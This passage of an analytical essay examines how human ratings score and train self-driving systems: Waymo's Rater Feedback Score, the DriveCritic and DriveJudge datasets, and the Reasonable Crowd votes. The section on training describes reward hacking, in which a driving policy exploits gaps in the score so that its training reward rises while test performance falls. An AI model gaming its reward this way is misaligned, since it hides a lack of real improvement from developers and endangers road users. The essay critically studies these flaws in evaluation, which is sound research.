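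Careful raters may instead decide that a blocked view made the braking necessary even though nobody appeared, and deduct nothing. But the published criteria include no instruction to do this, and they also list overreaction to distant or irrelevant road users as a fault.

### The Rater Feedback Score

A driving system's trajectory will rarely match any of the three rated ones exactly, so Xu and colleagues score it by how close it comes to them 3 and 5 seconds after the critical moment. They call this the Rater Feedback Score.

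Around each rated trajectory, the formula allows a margin of error. The margin grows with the speed at which the rated trajectory starts:

| Starting speed | Sideways at 3 s | Lengthwise at 3 s | Sideways at 5 s | Lengthwise at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 m/s (5 km/h) | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 0.9 m | 3.6 m |
| 6.2 m/s (22 km/h) | 0.75 m | 3.0 m | 1.35 m | 5.4 m |
| 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

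A new trajectory inside the margin receives the full score of the rated trajectory. Outside it, the score falls steeply:

score = rating × 0.1^(e − 1)

The number e is the error divided by the margin, in whichever direction gives the larger result. At each checkpoint, the new trajectory gets the best score it earns from any of the three rated trajectories. The final score is the average of the two checkpoint scores, with a minimum of 4.

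Suppose the highest-rated trajectory starts at 40 km/h, passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare after 3 seconds, and has a rating of 10. A new trajectory that passes 0.9 metres closer leaves the cyclist only 0.6 metres, but it still scores 10 at that checkpoint because its error is within the 1-metre margin. It would score 10 even if the raters had given a 5 to another trajectory that made exactly that closer pass, because the formula keeps the higher score.

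Because of the lengthwise margin, a trajectory that causes a collision can still get full marks. Suppose a rated trajectory starts at 40 km/h and stops 3 metres short of a pedestrian within 3 seconds. A new trajectory that stops 3.9 metres further on would hit the pedestrian but still get full marks at both checkpoints. How common such cases are depends on how often the best trajectory leaves little room.

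Some tolerance is necessary because a driver can usually handle a scene well in more than one way. But Xu and colleagues took the basic margins from a Waymo dataset for predicting how road users will move. An error of 1 metre may be small when predicting movement but large when a car is next to a cyclist.

The minimum of 4 also hides differences between bad trajectories. A path that hits someone can receive a 4, as can a safe path that resembles none of the three rated ones. If the raters gave a trajectory 0 because it would kill a pedestrian, a system that copies it exactly still gets 4. The worst score is only 6 points below the best, so a car would score higher on average by choosing a riskier path that earns either 10 or 4 over a certain 9, as long as the chance of a 4 is below one in six.

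*FROST-Drive* (2026), which describes another driving system, views the score more favourably, saying that it accepts any safe trajectory and heavily penalises potentially dangerous deviations. The steep fall outside the margin partly supports the second point, since a trajectory 1.4 metres off to the side at the first checkpoint scores about 4 instead of 10. But the formula uses only distances from rated trajectories, not distances to other road users, so it penalises a metre's deviation towards a cyclist exactly as much as a metre's deviation away from one.

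### Evidence that the score measures good driving

To validate the score, Xu and colleagues tested whether it rose when they changed a driving model in ways that should improve it. Their basic model scored 7.14. Training on the long-tail scenes raised this to 7.22, adding more cameras to 7.30, and sampling several answers when the model drives to 7.39. This is how a useful score should behave, but it does not show that the better-scoring models would crash less.

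Comparisons with closed-loop simulation provide stronger evidence. The best trajectory according to the Rater Feedback Score matched the best according to the simulation's measures 82% of the time. Average displacement error, the usual measure of how far a trajectory strays from the recorded one, matched the simulation 51% of the time. The raters' judgements therefore add information about good driving that distance from the recording does not capture. These comparisons do not show how well the score reflects the size of a risk, or hazards that never materialise in the recording.

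The main paper gives no figure for how closely the raters agreed. Waymo trained its raters and gave them fixed criteria, which should make their scores more consistent. But the raters at Virginia Tech often disagreed with each other even though they had a written protocol. Without agreement figures, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the difference between a 6 and an 8 comes from the driving or from the raters.

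### Training a car to raise the score

Developers use the score to train models as well as to compare finished systems. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, used it as the reward for a driving model. They first trained the model to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's long-tail scenes, then used reinforcement learning on the 479 scenes for which Waymo had published ratings.

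The second stage raised the score on Waymo's hidden test scenes from 7.91 to 7.99, the best result in the company's 2025 challenge. The average score doesn't show what improved. Under the standard deductions, a gain of 0.08 could mean one fewer safety fault in every 25 scenes, one fewer case of needless braking in every 12 or 13, or small changes in position that brought more trajectories inside the margins.

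Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, compared with 8.13 for the trajectories that the recorded cars drove. These similar scores don't mean that the model drove as safely as the recorded cars, because the cars had got through these scenes on real roads, while the model only had to produce five-second paths close to well-rated ones.

A system that trains on a score may also learn to exploit gaps in that score. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two gaps. A trajectory can do something implausible between the two checkpoints without losing points. The formula also counts only the best match, so a system can learn whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy.

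To close the gaps, they added checkpoints at 1, 2 and 4 seconds and replaced the best match with a weighted average over the rated trajectories. They trained on 338 rated scenes and tested on 100 others, using Waymo's original formula for the test. The test score rose from 7.70 to 8.21 with the modified reward, compared with a peak of 7.99 with the original formula. They chose the best version of each system by its score on the same 100 scenes, so both peaks are probably somewhat higher than the scores the systems would get on new scenes.

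In one comparison run, the training score kept rising, reaching 8.16, while the test score fell. The researchers call this a typical sign of reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure. With only 338 training scenes, the system may also have memorised what worked in them.

The modified formula still has no separate term for collisions. Lu and colleagues could have added penalties based on distances but set them to zero in their main system. Collision risk could therefore influence training only through the raters' scores, so any risk the raters overlooked was missing from the reward.

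### Results up to late 2026

Other researchers have also built on the score; *Outcome-Guided Distillation* (2026), for example, models its training objective on it. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is holding no formal challenges in 2026 but is keeping its leaderboards open. Waymo ranks entries by their average score across 11 scene types and allows six test submissions every 30 days. The submission limit makes it harder to tune a system to the hidden ratings by trial and error.

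In November 2026, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, reported the highest test score in their comparison of ten systems. The table shows the top five:

| System | All scenes | Pedestrian scenes | Cyclist scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGDriver | 8.110 | 8.100 | 7.854 |
| DriveMA | 8.075 | 8.055 | 7.893 |
| RAP (two models combined) | 8.043 | 8.034 | 7.760 |
| NTR | 7.998 | 7.978 | 7.813 |
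| Poutine | 7.986 | 7.953 | 7.833 |

GGDriver proposes 64 trajectories, examines the parts of the camera images that the car would drive through on each one, and ranks the trajectories by predicted quality. It learned this ranking from the Rater Feedback Score, which also determines its place on the leaderboard.

The best score has risen by only 0.12 points since Poutine's result in June 2025. All ten systems scored lower in cyclist scenes than in construction, intersection or pedestrian scenes. Cyclists may be harder to handle, raters may have been stricter in these scenes, or good trajectories may have varied more. The scores alone cannot show whether cyclists face more danger.

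### Added threats in high-scoring drives

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed criticism of the score in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* They selected 151 of Waymo's validation scenes and showed annotators a system's trajectory together with the one the recorded car drove. The annotators decided whether the system's trajectory added any threat. An automated procedure then assigned each threat to one of 32 types, most of them based on California's driver handbook, and people reviewed the unclear cases.

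The procedure found additional threats in 65% of the trajectories from a rebuilt version of Poutine and 51% of those from RAP. Even among the trajectories with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40% had additional threats.

These figures overstate the danger, because the list of threats also includes inefficient driving and drifting sideways for no reason. These driving-quality problems were the largest group for both systems. Threats in the collision group were less common, at 17% for Poutine and 9% for RAP. These are not crash rates, because the group includes trajectories that only head towards an obstacle. RAP's 9% is still high for a system that was near the top of the leaderboard.

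Sun and colleagues also argue that the Rater Feedback Score is unstable, because the worst tenth of scenes for Poutine and the worst tenth for RAP had only 25% in common. By their own threat labels, 73% of RAP's problem scenes were also problem scenes for Poutine. These percentages are not comparable, because the overlap expected by chance is about 10% for the worst tenth but about 50% for the threat labels, since annotators found threats from Poutine in roughly half of all scenes. When the researchers compared the worst half of scenes by Rater Feedback Score, the overlap was 70%.

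Their agreement figures are more useful, since Waymo's main paper has none. Three of the project's researchers gave the same label in 79% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Two annotators from outside the project were less consistent and struggled to work out the car's motion from a path drawn on camera images. Two of the three researchers had also been inconsistent until the team added more examples to the instructions. People can evidently learn to apply this standard, although part of what they learn is the team's own view of what counts as a threat.

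The team describes three trajectories that scored a perfect 10 despite an obvious problem. One headed for the edge of the road during a left turn, and the formula did not penalise this because it measures distances poorly on tight bends. In the other two cases, the raters themselves had given a 10 to risky trajectories, which went ahead where the recorded car had yielded to a cyclist in one scene and waited at an intersection in the other. The recorded driver may have been more careful than necessary. The researchers also picked these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples do not show how often raters prefer bolder driving.

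## Whether raters' choices reward safety, smoothness or assertiveness

If raters do give bold driving high marks, they may simply like how it looks. The hypothesis that raters mainly reward smoothness and assertiveness rests on three premises:

- Viewers can see how smooth or assertive a drive is.
- When two drives are equally dangerous, viewers choose the smoother or more assertive one.
- When the smoother or more assertive drive is also more dangerous, viewers still choose it.

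Only the last premise requires raters to accept a danger they can see. But raters can also make a car less safe by choosing on style when two drives seem equally dangerous. A rater who hasn't thought about what the parked van might hide will think both passes are safe and choose the one whose style they prefer.

Smoothness and assertiveness don't always go together. In the van scene, the faster pass is both smoother and more assertive. But in busier traffic, an assertive car often accelerates and brakes harder, so a rater who likes smooth driving would choose the other clip.

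### What viewers can see of a driving style

In *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed 202 online participants two simulated videos of an automated car. The aggressive car averaged 85 km/h with a following time of 0.9 seconds, and the defensive one averaged 72 km/h with 3.5 seconds. At those speeds the gaps would be about 21 and 70 metres, so viewers could tell the styles apart without judging speed. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how well the videos fitted their intended styles at 4.13 on average.

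This is weak evidence because each question named the driving style and listed its signs, such as higher speed and shorter distances. Pan and colleagues also didn't ask which drive people preferred.

People could tell driving styles apart without such hints when they could feel the car move. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues used a simulator on a moving platform to drive 32 people through the same short route in a calm and a dynamic style. After the first two runs, all but one person correctly identified which was calm and which was dynamic.

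Raters who watch clips do not feel any motion. Helou and colleagues say that comfort and speed are difficult to judge from a simulation. *DriveCritic* leaves one measure of comfort out of its analysis because comfort is subjective and hard to assess by eye. Raters can probably see assertiveness better than smoothness, because a clip shows how far a car gets and which gaps it takes. They can also see a sudden stop, but they may take it as a sign of danger rather than discomfort, as people did when they rated filmed near misses.

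### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

If people prefer assertive driving, assertive drivers at least should want an assertive car. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students. The students first drove a simulated 9.6-mile route. In a second session, they rode as passengers through parts of it in four styles: aggressive, defensive, their own and another student's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

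On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, with larger gaps, earlier braking and slower turns. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the researchers treated about 60 answers from 15 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The preference for caution was clear when the car had to change lanes in front of fast traffic and when it turned left at a junction. But in an easier lane change, several students had driven more cautiously than any of the other styles offered, and the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving.

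People were also poor at recognising their own driving. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. One student, shown a replay of their own drive, complained that the car had left more room than they would have.

These results are evidence against a general preference for assertive driving, but they don't show that the students were judging collision risk, because defensive driving is usually gentler as well as safer. Basu and colleagues had the students rate each style separately for comfort and safety but did not report those ratings, so it is unclear which mattered more. The students also answered as passengers choosing a car for everyday use. Someone asked which of two clips shows better driving might be less tolerant of a slow car.

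### Motion felt and motion watched

The moving simulator better shows how danger and comfort combine. Van Elburg and colleagues replayed the motion of a real car that had taken a bend and stopped at a stop sign. In half the conditions, a pedestrian crossed the road there. The accelerations were the same with and without the pedestrian, although the car waited longer for the pedestrian to cross. Participants turned a knob throughout each run to rate their comfort from 0 to 10.

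The dynamic style was less comfortable than the calm one. Adding the pedestrian made no significant difference in the calm style but roughly doubled the loss of comfort in the dynamic style. Since the car's motion had not changed, the extra discomfort must have come from what people saw or expected. The researchers think this happened because failing to stop would have had worse consequences with someone in the road.

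Part of the effect may come from the instructions. Before each participant's last four runs, the researchers falsely warned that the car might now hit the pedestrian. One participant objected that this warning had made the dynamic style seem more aggressive.

Van Elburg and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier simulator study in which people did not always prefer the defensive style when pedestrians crossed. That simulator didn't move, so participants saw hard braking without feeling it. If this explains the difference, people who watch clips will tolerate a dynamic style more than passengers would. But the two studies also used different scenes and questions, and neither showed the same drives both with and without motion.

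Developers can collect judgements from people riding in real cars. In *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers searched driving records for moments when a human driver took over. They sorted these moments into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to find scenes where driving style matters. A takeover reflects the judgement of someone who felt the car move, but it still depends on what that person noticed. A driver who overlooks the space behind a van will not take over because of it.

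### One expert's choices between progress and caution

The *DriveCritic* dataset comes close to testing what people choose when danger is equal. Each pair combines the path a human driver took over four seconds of a recorded drive with an alternative from a fixed library of paths. In the "progress-only" pairs, the alternative got noticeably further, and both paths had perfect scores for everything else, including collisions and time to collision. The other pairs set progress against lane keeping, with one path getting further but straying more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds.

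Raters chose the human driver's path in 608 of the 663 lane-keeping pairs in the test set and 304 of the 503 progress-only pairs. In the progress-only pairs, the human's path was always the slower one, so raters chose the slower path 60% of the time. This counts against the premise that people choose the more assertive drive when danger is equal. But the danger may not have been equal, since the recorded drivers may have slowed down for a hazard that the formulas did not measure.

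The main author, who had more than five years of research experience in automated driving, made all these choices. They refined a written guideline while labelling and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters. Using one expert makes the labels more consistent, but the dataset cannot show whether other people share that expert's idea of reasonable caution. Removing ambiguous pairs also makes preferences look clearer than they would be on the road, where a car must still act when the situation is ambiguous.

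The 4,564 training pairs involved even less human judgement. The researchers assumed that the human driver's path was better in every lane-keeping pair and used GPT-5, an AI model, to label the progress-only pairs. GPT-5's labels matched the expert's on 82% of the progress-only test pairs. If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, about one training label in eight would differ from the expert's choice.

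The trained model matched 76.0% of the expert's choices. Always picking the path that the human drove would have matched 78.2%, but the model's input did not identify that path, so the model could not simply apply this rule. "Human preference" in this dataset therefore coincides closely with one expert's approval of the recorded driver.

### The pairs that a later study removed

*DriveJudge* reuses these labels but describes them differently, saying that GPT-4 annotated the pairs and humans verified them. *DriveCritic*'s own account is more detailed and probably more reliable, although two researchers worked on both papers.

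*DriveJudge* also removed more pairs as ambiguous, which cut the test set from 1,166 to 862. The paper explains that many pairs showed two safe paths that differed only slightly, such as one where the car crept forward and one where it stayed still. It argues that forcing a choice between such paths adds noise.

The published numbers suggest that the removed pairs were far from a balanced selection:

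- Before the cut, the human driver's path had won 608 + 304 = 912 pairs.
- A score based on distance from the recorded path always favours the human driver's path. After the cut, it matched 70.53% of the 862 labels, which is 608 pairs.
- The number of wins for the human's path therefore fell by 304, and the researchers removed exactly 304 pairs. If the remaining labels are unchanged, the human's path had won every removed pair.

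The expert had also chosen the slower, human path in exactly 304 progress-only pairs. The simplest explanation is that these are the pairs the researchers removed. If so, 199 progress-only pairs remain, and the expert chose the faster path in all of them.

The results for EPDMS, a rule-based score, also fit this explanation. EPDMS favours the faster path when everything else is equal, so it would have been wrong on all 304 of those pairs. It matched about 483 labels before the pairs were removed and 487 afterwards, so removing them eliminated almost none of its correct answers.

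*DriveJudge* does not break down the removed pairs by type, so this remains an inference. Many of them may have been hard to decide. If the inference is right, the cleaned test no longer contains any case where the slower of two otherwise equal paths is labelled better. A system tuned to such labels could learn to always prefer more progress, even though the original expert more often chose caution.

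### The Reasonable Crowd votes

Researchers need pairs that include dangerous driving to test whether style outweighs danger. Helou and colleagues' dataset, *The Reasonable Crowd*, contains many. They created 576 trajectories through 92 scenes and showed them as 3D animations. Sixty-five raters, who first had to pass a test on easy pairs, gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

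The scenes were fairly simple. They took place in sunny weather on two small maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users didn't react to the car. But the driving was often bad. The researchers scored each trajectory against 14 rules on matters such as collisions, clearance, yielding and the speed limit, and the average trajectory broke four. About 14% of the pairs included a collision.

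Helou and colleagues used the votes to calculate a score for each trajectory, then labelled the higher-scoring one in each pair as more reasonable. The median rater agreed with these labels 84.1% of the time, so about one answer in six went against the label. Agreement varied widely between pairs:

| Votes for the more popular clip | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 180 |
| Over 60%, up to 70% | 146 |
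| Over 70%, up to 80% | 325 |
| Over 80%, up to 90% | 268 |
| Over 90% | 763 |

In the 180 pairs with almost no consensus, the two drives may have been equally good, or raters may have had different priorities. Some raters may also have been unable to tell whether the car had hit something, because the animations did not always make this clear. The vote counts do not show which of these explanations apply.

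The researchers compared the labels with a rulebook that experts wrote without seeing the votes. The rulebook ranks most of its 14 rules by importance, with collisions at the top. Each trajectory is judged by the most important rule it breaks, and the one whose rule is less important is rated better. If that rule is the same for both, the one with the smaller violation is rated better. The rulebook matched 78.9% of the labels on pairs it could compare.

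None of the rulebook's rules rewards progress or measures smoothness directly. If raters had mainly been rewarding these qualities, the rulebook should have matched their choices less well, unless the qualities happened to coincide with following rules such as staying in lane. But the researchers had chosen scenes that put the rules in conflict, and the car often broke several of them. When both drives are competent, as in the van scene, raters have fewer faults to notice, and style may matter more.

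The 78.9% also doesn't show that raters put avoiding collisions first. Only about 14% of pairs contained a collision, so a rulebook could get all of those pairs wrong and still match as many as 86% of the labels. A separate figure for pairs with collisions would be more informative.

### Votes for and against caution

Helou and colleagues describe several pairs in detail. Four of them help to separate safety from style:

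| Clip that won | Clip that lost | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a pedestrian in the road slowly | Passes the pedestrian much faster | 33 to 1 |
| Crosses slightly onto the wrong side of the road | Passes very close to a vehicle on the right | 14 to 0 |
| Stays in lane near a pedestrian who is off the road | Changes lane to leave the pedestrian more room | 14 to 0 |
| Hits a vehicle | Hits a pedestrian | 29 to 5 |

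The vote for the slow pass is the clearest evidence that visible danger can outweigh assertiveness. Almost every rater chose the slower car, even though it broke Helou and colleagues' clearance rule by more. The rule requires more room at higher speeds, so the slower car must have come closer to the pedestrian. The researchers concluded that their rule needed to depend more strongly on speed. The raters' choice makes physical sense, since a slower car can stop sooner and would do less harm if it hit someone.

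Raters also accepted a small breach of the rules to keep away from another vehicle. The two collision clips provide little evidence about preferences for driving style, but most raters considered who would be hurt. These choices are consistent with Pohl and colleagues' survey, in which 90% of votes went against the unsafe trajectory.

By contrast, all 14 raters rejected the lane change that gave more room to someone beside the road, and preferred the car that made no allowance for that person stepping out. Helou and colleagues interpret this as the crowd finding the lane change too conservative, but they did not ask raters for reasons, which they recommend doing in future. The extra room is useful mainly if the person might step out, so this pair of clips resembles the van scene more than the other pairs do.

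The 14 raters who all rejected the lane change may have been right. A lane change carries its own risk, and the pedestrian may already have been far enough away. Researchers would have to compare the chance that the pedestrian steps into the road with the chance that the lane change causes a crash, and the clips show neither. With only 14 raters, unanimity also doesn't rule out disagreement among similar people. Even if one in five would have chosen the lane change, a group of 14 would all reject it about 4% of the time.

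Helou and colleagues selected these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs cannot show how often raters choose safety over style. Raters in other studies were not always cautious. One of Bıyık and Sadigh's ten participants accepted what looked like near misses if the car kept its speed, and Dandekar and colleagues found that people voted less cautiously after watching the car drive well than after watching it crash. Still, there is little evidence that raters usually prefer a drive they can see is more dangerous. The more serious concern is that they treat a possible danger as no danger and then choose the drive that looks more normal.

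Rules written by experts can misjudge danger as well. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) used the same votes to check a new set of rules. The paper notes that a clearance rule can score a drive by its worst moment or by the sum of all its violations. Suppose one car comes 0.5 metres too close at one measurement, and another comes 0.2 metres too close at four. The first car is worse by the worst moment (0.5 against 0.2), but the second is worse by the sum (0.8 against 0.5). Votes can show which formula fits people's judgement better, but neither formula estimates the chance of a crash.

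### How a model can reverse a 29-to-5 vote

Most raters chose hitting the vehicle over hitting the pedestrian, but two models trained on the votes gave the opposite result. One used logistic regression, which adds up weighted rule violations much like the reward functions described earlier. The other was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees.

The models received only the differences between the two clips' scores on the 14 rules. They weren't built to always count a collision with a pedestrian for more than other violations, so they had to learn its importance from the votes. Most pairs contain no collision, and many of those that do probably show little about how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than a vehicle.

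Suppose a logistic model has learned a penalty of 3 points for hitting a pedestrian, and the following violations occur in the two clips:

- hitting the pedestrian: 3 points
- hitting the vehicle: 2 points for the impact and 1.5 for passing too close to other vehicles, or 3.5 in total

The model predicts that 62% of raters would choose the clip in which the car hits the pedestrian. With a penalty of 6 points, it would predict that 92% choose the other clip.

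Suppose that in most training pairs with a pedestrian collision, the other clip shows no violation. With a penalty of 3, the model predicts that 95% of raters will reject the collision, and with a penalty of 6, 99.8%. Both predictions are right, so these pairs give little reason to prefer the higher penalty. The researchers also tuned a setting that discourages large weights, a common precaution against fitting noise. That setting can keep the penalty low if few pairs test it.

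The labels also leave out the margin of each vote. Helou and colleagues trained the models only on which clip had the higher score, so a vote of 29 to 5 could count the same as one of 18 to 16. They also tested the models on scenes held out from training, so a model's training data may not have included a choice similar to this one.

The error barely affects overall accuracy, because one pair is only 0.06% of the dataset. The random forest matched 82.3% of all labels, more than the safety-first rulebook, even though it ranked hitting the pedestrian as the better option in this pair. Helou and colleagues argue that the rulebook is still better in this respect. They suggest giving pairs with collisions more weight in training, which would help only if those pairs include enough choices between different kinds of harm.

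### Rules that votes can and cannot override

Developers can avoid such reversals by not letting votes decide basic safety. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) write traffic rules as logical formulas with adjustable weights. Their algorithm looks for weights that score the preferred clip in each pair higher, while the rules stay in force. In a small study with a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, the method captured people's preferences about as well as existing methods and did notably better when the researchers took safety into account.

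*DriveJudge* gives human judgement more power over the rules. Annotators watched recordings of human driving that had scored badly on at least some rules and said whether the driving was reasonable. If they approved of a drive that scored badly on a rule, the researchers labelled that rule as irrelevant to the scene and trained their AI model to ignore it there. This works well for lane keeping when a car has to pass a stopped truck. But the researchers also applied the procedure to collisions and time to collision, so if an annotator overlooks a near miss, the model learns to ignore the rule that detected it.

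Two things reduce this risk. The model's instructions state that both safety rules always matter when other road users or obstacles are visible. The annotators also rejected some visibly dangerous driving, such as a car creeping too close to pedestrians during a right turn. Overall, they judged 15.3% of the two-second samples to be failures.

Fixed rules protect only against the dangers that developers have written down. A minimum distance from pedestrians would not slow the car beside the van, because no pedestrian is in view. A developer could instead require the car to be able to stop before reaching anyone who might emerge, and let raters choose only among drives that meet this requirement. The car would then slow down in every drive they compare, and raters could decide only how gently it does so.
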